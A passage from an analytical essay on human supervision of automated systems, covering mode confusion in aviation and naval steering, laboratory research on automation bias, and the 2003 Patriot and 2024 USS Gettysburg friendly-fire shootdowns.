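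People who are mistaken about the mode can also fail to realize that they have a decision to make, as with a Patriot operator who does not know that the battery is in automatic mode. Similarly, a programmer who wrongly thinks an AI agent will ask before running a command might see no reason to step in.

Some evidence means the same thing in every mode, so a supervisor who is confused about the mode can still use it. The approach chart for Strasbourg gave a minimum height at nine nautical miles from the airport's radio beacon. By comparing the altimeter with that figure, the crew could have seen that they were too low, whatever they believed about the autopilot. The cockpit recording contains no sign that they made the comparison.

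### What changed afterwards

Airbus later changed the A320's window so that a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appears as "-3300". This makes the two settings hard to confuse, but only for a pilot who looks at the window. The FAA's account includes no figures on whether mode errors became less common.

There is better evidence for ground-proximity warning systems, which monitor an aircraft's height above the ground and sound an alarm if it is about to hit something. They can alert a crew to the consequences of a mode error, though they do not prevent the error itself. According to the FAA, the United States averaged 2.8 accidents a year in which crews flew working aircraft into the ground in the five years before the alarms became mandatory in 1975. After 1978, the FAA lists only three such accidents, one in 1985 and two in 1989. Air traffic procedures changed too, so the alarms may not explain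 the whole fall. But the fall is large, and in at least 35 confidential reports between 1983 and 1991, crews said that an alarm had prevented an accident.

Air Inter had left the alarms off its A320s after trials in the 1970s produced many false warnings. In a simulation for the Ministry of Transport and Tourism, an alarm would have sounded 18 seconds before the Strasbourg crash, and a crew would typically have needed about 13 seconds to react and stop the descent. The investigators did not conclude that an alarm would certainly have saved the flight. The older alarm available to Air Inter would have given false warnings earlier on the same approach if the aircraft was flying fast, and a crew used to ignoring them would probably have ignored the real one.

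The Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers* reports that the Navy decided to replace the touchscreen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones, starting in 2020. Sailors had said in a survey that they preferred physical controls, but this isn't evidence that they make fewer mistakes with them. A pair of levers makes mismatched throttles easier to see and feel, but a helmsman still can't tell from the levers which console controls the rudder.

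In 1993, Sarter and Woods suggested that systems accept a change only when everyone involved had agreed to it, but they worried that requiring this for every input would defeat the purpose of dividing the work. Moving a warship's steering from one console to another is rare and important enough to justify the extra step, and backup manual mode had removed that safeguard on the McCain.

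## Laboratory experiments on automation bias

Experimenters give people an automated aid, make it fail at chosen moments and record who notices. They can therefore count both the mistakes people catch and the ones they miss, whereas accident investigators seldom see the mistakes that supervisors caught. Experimenters also know what else was on the screen when the aid failed.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known of these experiments in 1999. They had 80 students use a simple flight simulator. As Skitka describes it, the students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group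 that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the map and gauges were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while people without it missed 0.18 (3%). These misses were omission errors. People with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the map or gauge that contradicted the aid was on the same screen.

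The aid still improved overall performance. People who had it responded correctly to 88.7 events out of 100, against 83.7 for those who did not. But the aid itself was right on 88, so the participants did almost exactly as well as it would have done alone. They responded correctly to about 5.6 of the 12 events on which it failed, but got about five wrong of the 88 on which it was correct. Some of those five errors were probably slips by people busy with the joystick rather than rejections of good advice.

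The aid's mistakes misled participants even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. These participants relied on the aid more than their own estimates of its accuracy justified, which is consistent with Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

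Professional pilots make the same errors as students working for course credit, who may not try very hard. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and colleagues (1998) had airline pilots fly simulated flights during which the automation sometimes failed. One failure was a false engine-fire message. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. Researchers therefore can't find out what people checked simply by asking them. Fogarty's team had the same difficulty with the Vincennes crew.

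### Workload and time pressure

The participants in the 1999 experiment had several things to do at once, which seems to matter a great deal. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed either high or low throughout for some participants, and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

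After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at spotting the malfunctions it missed. When the experimenters removed the steering and fuel tasks, people detected these malfunctions very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability was constant.

A supervisor has few reminders to check a machine that behaves consistently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that participants made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Improving a machine reduces the number of errors a supervisor must catch, but it can also make the supervisor less likely to catch each one.

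Giving supervisors nothing else to do may not be enough to prevent automation bias, despite the result for people who only had to monitor. Later research found the bias in people with a single task too, and more of it when checking was more complex, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). The two findings are compatible if a single task protects people only when they can see the error at a glance. Working through a long calculation to find a mistake can overload someone even if it is their only task.

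Time pressure features prominently in accident reports, but its effect on automation bias is hard to assess. Cummings and colleagues describe several experiments in which people over-relied on a computer. In one, commercial pilots accepted computer-generated flight plans that were much worse than the alternatives. In another, Cummings found automation bias when a decision aid recommended a single way to redirect missiles to new targets. All the studies they describe involved time pressure, so the results show that the bias occurs when people are hurried, but not how much of it the hurry causes. To measure that, an experimenter would have to give people different amounts of time for the same decisions.

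The evidence is clearer on how people manage their work when they are hurried. Cummings and colleagues cite an experiment by Tulga and Sheridan in which people under a heavy workload planned less far ahead the faster new tasks arrived. In another, Moray and others gave people the best rule for choosing their next task, but under enough time pressure people could not follow it and fell back on much worse rules of their own. An instruction to verify every recommendation could fail in the same way, since the operator may agree with it but have no time to carry it out.

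Interruptions add to the load. Switching attention between tasks makes people slower and less accurate, and even considering a switch impairs their performance. A supervisor who monitors one display while answering messages on another experiences these effects repeatedly.

Automating more of the work can relieve the pressure on a supervisor, but it can also hide the evidence they need. Cummings and Bruni tested two displays with military personnel assigning missiles to missions. One display listed the missiles' capabilities and the missions' requirements in detail, and its users found it too much work. The other presented the information graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow the options, but its users felt they could not see enough to understand the problem fully.

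### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore machines that are right. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when someone prefers their own judgement despite evidence that the machine's is better. Cummings and colleagues report anecdotes of soldiers in Afghanistan who underused ground robots because they distrusted them. Experiments have found that people may refuse capable automation even when doing the work themselves is very demanding.

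Trust in a particular machine also changes with experience. It falls sharply after the first failure and recovers as the machine keeps working correctly. After another failure, it falls again but recovers faster. In simulated drone reconnaissance missions, Dixon, Wickens and Chang found that automation with many false alarms disrupted operators far more than automation that missed problems. They recommended against using decision aids less than 70% reliable. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are also a common reason people stop using automation altogether. Air Inter had left ground-proximity alarms off its A320s because of false alarms.

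It is less clear whether people treat advice differently because it comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites a study by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised machine experts more heavily than human experts with the same error rate. But in a medical experiment by Gaube and colleagues, humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made people less accurate regardless of the label.

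If Gaube's result holds generally, part of what researchers call automation bias is a willingness to follow advice from any source. A human analyst's second opinion would then have the same weakness unless the analyst reached it independently. The air-defence adviser on the Vincennes showed the same willingness when he relied on his colleagues' reports.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment to examine over-reliance and aversion together, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents tried to identify aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. This design lets researchers distinguish people who give up a right answer because of bad advice from people who keep a wrong answer despite good advice.

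The people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge or experience relied on it too much, and the over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with superficial knowledge of a subject overestimate their understanding of it. How people used the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI, and whether the experimenters had described the adviser as highly competent.

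The sample is large enough that the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one country or one group of students. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people their knowledge of AI, and people who know a lot about AI differ from others in many other ways. The survey also measured only how people respond to advice in front of them. Respondents had no second task, had not spent an hour on uneventful monitoring beforehand, and were not responsible for a real aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in because relatively junior personnel do this kind of identification. That is a fair point about rank, but junior operators have practised the task and work under orders.

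### Expertise, training and accountability

Expertise helps, but not enough to make an expert's approval safe. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference* reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped mainly when the suggestion was wrong, but even then very experienced readers misjudged more than half of the cases.

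These radiologists could check the AI's suggestions against the mammograms themselves, and they read images one at a time, without having to operate a joystick. But a real AI product that was wrong on 30% of cases would probably lose its users' trust quickly, so the figures may not apply to ordinary practice. Experience also does not help with every type of error. In Mosier's research, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, perhaps because they had spent more years using automation that worked.

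*Source-Dependent Deference* repeats the radiologists' test with an AI agent as the reader. The agent gave its own reading of an image, then received false findings and had to revise or defend its position. How readily it gave way depended on the supposed source of the findings, although the comparison between sources was less clean than in Gaube's experiment. The agent's behaviour suggests that replacing a human reviewer with an AI model does not by itself eliminate undue deference. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether a language model that audits computer code for security flaws relies too heavily on a scanning tool's assurances.

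In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft-identification survey to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 demographically similar people from the earlier survey, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. The researchers had reasons to expect either result. Officers preparing for fast-moving battles might hand too much over to machines, but the cadets also take courses on AI and military technology, and expect to use such systems in combat.

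The comparison can't isolate the effect of the cadets' education, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge. Fewer than half of the cadets they contacted completed the survey. They also collected the cadets' answers about two years after publishing the results for the general public. In those two years many people of the cadets' age started using AI chatbots, so the cadets might have learned as much from ChatGPT as from West Point. Military training can also teach people to trust a system too much, as it did with the Patriot crews of 2003.

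Skitka tested training more directly, by randomly assigning 144 students to different kinds of training. The experimenters told one group that it could check the aid's instructions and another that it must. They told a third group that it must check, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong instructions, the first group followed 3.84 on average, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group's improvement was statistically significant. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen or adding a second crew member made no difference.

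None of this training reduced omission errors. A likely explanation is that a missing alert gives people no occasion to recall their training, as a wrong instruction does. To catch an event that the aid has failed to announce, a person has to watch the gauges constantly, and Bainbridge thought people could not sustain that sort of vigilance.

Making people answer for their decisions has had mixed results. In a 2000 study cited by Cummings and colleagues, participants in a flight simulation who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of both kinds and did better overall. But similar demands had no significant effect on airline pilots in an experiment by Mosier and colleagues. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of these demands, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Perhaps the experimenters could add little to the responsibility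 that professional pilots already felt. It is also possible that conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more, in which case making other pilots feel accountable might have no effect.

### When not checking is reasonable

A supervisor who seldom checks a reliable machine isn't necessarily complacent. Checking takes time and attention from other tasks, and when errors are rare most checks find nothing. Even an ideal supervisor would look at the gauges only some of the time, and so would miss some failures. A missed failure shows only that the person wasn't looking at that moment. To establish complacency, a researcher has to show that people checked less often than the effort of checking and the risk of failure justified.

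Skitka used written scenarios to test whether automation bias remains when checking takes almost no effort. In one, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether it was overheating. The students could see both readings and how reliable each source was. On a scale from -1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), they averaged 0.04, so they had no real preference for the computer. They were more likely to follow either source when it was more reliable. Scenarios about a car and an aircraft gave similar results.

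Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulator had mostly failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking at them and deciding to trust the aid over them. Research on AI explanations also suggests that the effort of checking matters. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but according to *Trusting the Tool* they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This is roughly what we would expect if people ration their attention sensibly.

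In the reactor scenario, the students did tend to follow whichever source recommended shutting the reactor down. Their average was 0.36 when that source was the computer and -0.38 when it was the gauges. The preference was stronger when a wrong decision to keep running could release radioactivity, which is reasonable, but it also appeared when there was no danger to health. Some people who follow a machine's recommendation to act may simply prefer acting to doing nothing.

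But sensible rationing of attention does not explain everything in the flight simulator. Participants thought that nearly one in five of the aid's instructions was wrong, and they could have checked each one by looking at another part of the same screen. If they were saving their attention for the joystick, they should have steered better than people without the aid, but they steered no better and reported just as much effort. Teaching people about the errors cut the number of wrong instructions they followed by about a third, without making the gauges any easier to read. And the pilots who remembered cues that were never there do not seem to have skipped a check deliberately.

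The effort of checking probably explains a good deal of the reliance on automation in these experiments, and habit and inattention probably explain much of the rest. The participants also had little to lose, so a level of checking that was reasonable for them could be far too low for someone approving a missile launch. Outside the laboratory, the reviewer often has to put in the effort of checking while somebody else suffers from the errors. A reviewer with a long queue may be rational to approve everything quickly, but this leaves the organisation without an effective check.

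#### An illustration with invented figures

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations and 2% are wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of the wrong ones and rejects 1% of the correct ones.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Correct recommendations | about 970 | about 10 | 980 |

The reviewer catches eight errors, lets twelve through and blocks about ten good recommendations. This raises the share of approved recommendations that are correct from 98%, for the machine alone, to about 98.8%. The reviewer is 40 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a correct one, but there are 49 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so more than half of the rejections are mistaken.

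The value of the review depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If blocking a good recommendation is as harmful as approving a bad one, the reviewer makes things slightly worse, because the total number of mistakes rises from 20 to about 22. If a rejection only sends the recommendation for a second look, while an approved error could kill someone, catching eight errors easily justifies ten delays. Even if mistaken rejections did no harm, the reviewer would have to examine 125 recommendations for each error caught, so the review is worthwhile only if preventing one error is worth more than the effort of 125 checks.

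Now suppose the engineers improve the machine until only 0.2% of its recommendations are wrong, while the reviewer stays as good as before. Out of 1,000 recommendations, two are wrong. On average, the reviewer catches fewer than one of them and still blocks about ten good recommendations. A reviewer who learns that more than nine out of ten of their objections were mistaken has good reason to object less often, and will then be less likely to stop the next real error.

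## The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries engaged eleven targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, all successfully engaged. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three aircrew died. The military calls mistaken attacks on one's own side fratricides. The count comes from *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. After the war, a general asked his team how the Army had got into this situation.

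The Vincennes crew had misread correct data. The Patriot crews read their displays correctly, but the displays showed missiles that were not there.

### From radar to launch

According to the Army manual *FM 44-100-2*, a Patriot battery relies on one radar to detect, classify, identify and track targets and to guide its missiles. The computer classifies an object as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, based on its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an IFF query. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's transmissions, so it endangers the crew beside the radar. The crew works in a van called the engagement control station, and a battalion command post coordinates several batteries.

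A soldier must approve each launch in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode they can veto a launch or abort a missile already in flight. As Hawley (2017) complains in *Patriot Wars*, automatic mode gives operators few other ways to influence the computer's decisions.

Engineers adapted this mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the Gulf War of 1991, when Patriot had to intercept Iraqi Scud missiles too quickly for a person to direct each step. By 2002, Kahn and colleagues report, automatic engagement was the default in Army guidance.

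### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado began descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. Their display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The crew fired, and the interceptor killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

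The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The Patriot computer's classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado with no IFF reply could satisfy them. The inquiry thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

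The crew had few ways to check the computer. Their equipment for sending encrypted IFF queries worked, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not indicate. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's system. Loading it would not have helped if the whole transponder had lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no data link showing which friendly aircraft were nearby.

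According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about one minute to decide, but Hawley reported in 2007 that they had under 10 seconds. The two figures may cover different intervals, such as the time from the first warning and the time left once the computer was ready to engage, but neither the Ministry nor Hawley explains the difference.

If the crew did have a minute, they could have waited. The inquiry found that the Tornado's flight path would soon have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the crew could not have known this, and waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had concentrated on generic threats and covered little about the weapons they might meet in Iraq or how to recognise false alarms.

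US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command found no negligence, and nobody faced discipline.

According to the British summary, the crew decided to engage and launched the missile, but the summary does not specify the battery's mode. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed the launch in semi-automatic mode. If that happened here, requiring human approval did not prevent the shootdown of the Tornado because the person approving had almost no information that could distinguish a missile from a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

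### The F/A-18

On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying past Karbala, in central Iraq, on their way back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery reported one of them to its battalion command post as an Iraqi missile, and the command post labelled the track accordingly. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops under its protection.

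In Central Command's summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made operators at all three sites "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same hostile missile. The second battery launched two interceptors, which killed Lieutenant Nathan White. White saw them launch and tried to evade them, but they reached him in less than 10 seconds, according to his father's account in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

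The reports from the two separate radars may have had the same cause, which would make them weaker evidence than they appeared. Hawley attributes the false missile track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. *Machine Failing* describes "ghost tracks", false ballistic missiles that can appear when neighbouring Patriot radars follow the same aircraft. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Theodore Postol, a weapons analyst at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, speculated about how two similar radars might produce such a ghost. If this explanation is right, the second battery's report was no more independent than the repeated reports of a descent aboard the Vincennes.

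According to Central Command's summary, the operators mistook White's aircraft for a missile. The summary does not explain the error. Hawley believes the launch crew fired at an empty point in the sky, and that the interceptor then switched on its own seeker to find the missile and found the F/A-18 instead. On his account, the crew may not have known they had hit an aircraft.

### The order to make the launchers ready

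The second battery's launchers had probably been on standby until moments before they fired. Hawley writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made them ready. Making the launchers ready was therefore the way to approve an engagement, although the control's name did not suggest approval.

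As the supposed missile approached, the battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order allowed the first available launcher to fire. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure, which would make the launch a case of mode confusion, like the steering mix-up on the McCain.

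Central Command's official summary, as quoted by NBC News, supports part of this story. It says that the command post "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", that two interceptors launched, and that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining launch status. The quoted passages do not mention automatic mode.

The evidence that the battery was in automatic mode comes from Hawley. In the 2005 Army laboratory report *The Human Side of Automation*, he and his colleagues wrote that Patriot had engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode". That description fits the F/A-18 shootdown, because the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Hawley's account of the battery's mode is credible because his team had also read documents from the official inquiries, parts of which are classified, but the published official summary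 does not confirm it.

It is less certain that the director fired unintentionally. According to the official summary, the command post "had to quickly launch a countermissile", and the Washington Post reported that the post had ordered the launch. If so, the director understood the order and was wrong only in taking the track for a missile. A clearer indication of the mode would then have made no difference. Even if Hawley is right about the director's intentions, a delay would have saved White only if someone had used it to discover that the track was false.

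An Army board thought there was enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch, and recommended reprimanding the director. Hawley considered the board's view hindsight, which seems reasonable given how briefly the interceptors were in flight. A Central Command spokeswoman later said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Nine successes and 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Other sensors had confirmed eight of the nine intercepts, and the ninth had probably succeeded. But the board also found that the system's operating procedures were "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust Patriot's software. Such procedures and training would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the nine missiles appeared among some 41,000 coalition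 flights, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

A computer that is almost always right about aircraft can still give unreliable missile warnings in such conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that Patriot mistook one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile. It would identify 99.975% of those flights correctly but produce about ten false missile warnings over the war. With only nine real missiles, more than half of its missile warnings would be false.

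Two of the eleven launches (18%) were mistakes. The rate of false warnings is unknown, because a count of launches leaves out the false tracks that crews ignored or that disappeared. There were probably more than two false warnings. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had spent the war with a Patriot battery, found evidence of friendly aircraft appearing on Patriot radars as incoming missiles.

The successes were all against ballistic missiles, so they are also no evidence that the computer can recognise an anti-radiation missile. Patriot units launched at ten supposed ballistic missiles, and nine were real. Their only launch at a supposed anti-radiation missile hit the Tornado and killed its crew, though a single case cannot establish an error rate.

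### How the crews learned to trust Patriot

The psychologist Bonnie Muir argued in the 1980s that trust in a machine grows much as trust in a person does. People notice that the machine behaves predictably, come to regard it as dependable, and eventually have faith that it will cope with situations they haven't seen.

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray reported an experiment in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Lee and Moray could predict a person's trust from the plant's recent performance, its faults and the person's previous level of trust. Because people carry over some of their earlier trust, their trust lags behind changes in a machine's reliability.

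Lee and See's 2004 review adds that trust can be more or less specific. One operator might trust a system as a whole, while another might trust it to track ballistic missiles but doubt it when an aircraft is descending towards a friendly base. Only the second would have had a reason to hesitate before firing on the Tornado.

The Patriot crews had little opportunity to develop such specific trust. Few soldiers had seen the system in combat, so much of their confidence came from training and from its reputation in 1991. The military and the manufacturer had claimed success rates of up to 80%, but according to NBC News, Congress's audit office later found that Patriots had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds. *Machine Failing* recounts how a timing error in Patriot's software let through a Scud that killed 28 soldiers in 1991. The error showed that the software could be wrong, but it would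 not have taught crews to expect false missiles, because the system had failed to track a real one.

According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and the Army did not include it in operator training, so operators who had not heard of it could not adjust their trust in the system to account for it.

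After the Tornado shootdown, commanders trusted the system less and put the launchers on standby. This delayed the launch but did not help the crews judge whether a missile track was real.

### Undisciplined automation

Hawley traces the crews' mistakes to what he calls "undisciplined automation". Designers left operators whatever tasks the system could not handle, as in the plants Bainbridge described. For Patriot crews, those tasks included correcting the computer's classification errors, but nobody had tested whether soldiers could do this.

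Inadequate training made the problem worse. The Army's inquiry criticised the training's emphasis on "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Army had cut training and crew experience after 1991. Its personnel system tended to put inexperienced people in important positions and moved soldiers on before they could become expert. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever its official mode.

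Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's study, was worried about vigilance and described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His description fits supervisory control, but inattention does not explain the shootdowns very well. Both crews noticed the false missiles and responded quickly, but they lacked a picture of the friendly aircraft around them, which they would have needed to build before the warning. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, so even alert crews may have had little reason to build one.

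In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned the Army about using automatic mode. He has an interest in showing that the warning was right, but he wrote it before the accidents, and an investigator told him that it had predicted everything that went wrong. However, Hawley thinks psychologists like himself are good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make but poor at predicting when or how often.

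### Rival causes

The simplest alternative explanation for the Tornado shootdown is the broken transponder. The British inquiry found that a reply to the encrypted query would have prevented both the classification and the launch, however much the crew trusted the computer. But the Defense Science Board noted that encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises. The Army therefore had good reason to teach crews that a missing reply was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

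IFF problems explain much less about the F/A-18 shootdown if Hawley is right about the false track. An IFF query to a nonexistent missile will get no reply, even if every transponder in the area is working.

Communications also played a different role in each case. The British inquiry thought a fuller view of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. On 2 April, the batteries could talk to their command post, but this made everyone more certain of the same mistake. A link to another Patriot radar is less useful than one to a different source, such as the Air Force's record of its own flights. The Defense Science Board found that the military was a long way from sharing such information reliably, so a battery could be "very much alone".

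Narrower classification rules might well have saved the Tornado, though rules that are too narrow could miss a real missile. They are less clearly a solution to ghost tracks, which may look like ballistic missiles because the radar data themselves are wrong.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding puts more weight on how the Pentagon bought Patriot's software, as he does with Aegis. He doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because they would still have had little time or information with which to overrule the computer. This seems largely right for the Tornado shootdown. The crew's best option was to wait, but an experienced crew might also have decided waiting was too dangerous.

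But the Army's choices after it received the system deserve a good share of the blame. The acquisition process did not force the Army to make automatic engagement the default, since the original guidance had advised against it. The Army also did not need new software to tell crews about classification errors already found in testing.

Trust in the computer probably mattered more in the second case. The crew that shot down the Tornado received no IFF reply, faced what looked like a direct threat to themselves and had almost no outside information. By 2 April, the Army knew that Patriot could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, yet people at three sites still took agreement between Patriot units as confirmation.

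### Patriot and Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Both systems can identify threats and launch missiles automatically, and both let people intervene. But the Army encouraged crews to rely on Patriot's automation, whereas the Navy preferred human judgement. Several sailors on an Aegis ship take part in identifying an aircraft, even when the system could do it alone. A Navy training document from 1991 warned that IFF equipment might malfunction and advised sending friendly aircraft to inspect any contact that did not reply.

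The contrast is only partial. The same document told sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and the contact gave no correct reply, and the Patriot crew made much the same assumption about the Tornado. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of Navy policy, because a cruiser has more people to share the work than a Patriot van. Members of a larger team can still convince one another of something false, as the crew of the Vincennes had already done.

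Hawley reports that the Army nevertheless tested a new fire coordination centre modelled on the combat information centre of a Navy Aegis cruiser. The new centre would take over firing decisions from the existing vans. In a test that Hawley's team observed in 2006, simulated fratricides like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". But the unit had not met its training goals beforehand, so the test could not show how well the centre would have worked with a properly trained crew.

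### What changed afterwards

The most immediate change came after the F/A-18 was lost, when the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot units launched no more missiles in that war, but Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles either, so nobody learned whether permission would have come in time to stop one. Hawley thought it often would not, and reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

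The Army also added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to explicitly consent to each engagement. *Not by widgets alone*, Hawley's 2011 article in Armed Forces Journal, describes it as a replacement for leaving launchers on standby. The setting addresses the danger that an order to get ready will start an automatic launch. It would not have helped the Tornado if, as seems likely, the Patriot crew consciously decided to fire.

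Other changes gave crews more information. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links between battalions and higher headquarters, and software to improve classification. The British inquiry led to recommendations that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn its crew of any IFF failure. These measures would have helped even if the Patriot crew had trusted the computer completely.

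Training changed more slowly. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) quotes a Defense Science Board recommendation that crews practise on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But by 2017 it had not made the training substantially longer, and Hawley reported that crews in operational tests still made similar mistakes, particularly when the test departed from the script.

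## USS Gettysburg and the Navy's own fighter, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier it was protecting, the USS Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. Like the Patriot crews of 2003, the cruiser's crew mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. The Patriot crews had few people to ask, but the Gettysburg was in radio contact with the rest of its strike group, including people who knew that the jets were American.

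The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigation concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it.

### The night of the shootdown

The Truman's strike group had entered the Red Sea on 14 December to take over operations against the Houthis, an Iran-backed Yemeni movement that was attacking ships there. On the evening of 21 December, the group launched its first strike on Houthi positions. The Houthis responded with anti-ship cruise missiles and drones, and the group spent several hours defending itself, according to Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*. A US official told TWZ that the group had shot down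 two cruise missiles and two drones (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*).

*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) uses the Navy's report to reconstruct what happened next. At 23:23 UTC, the Gettysburg detected two incoming tracks. About a minute later, it announced by radio that it was engaging the first, and fired in what the crew believed was self-defence. It fired at the second about 40 seconds after that. Marine Corps Times puts the launches slightly later, at 23:25 and 23:26.

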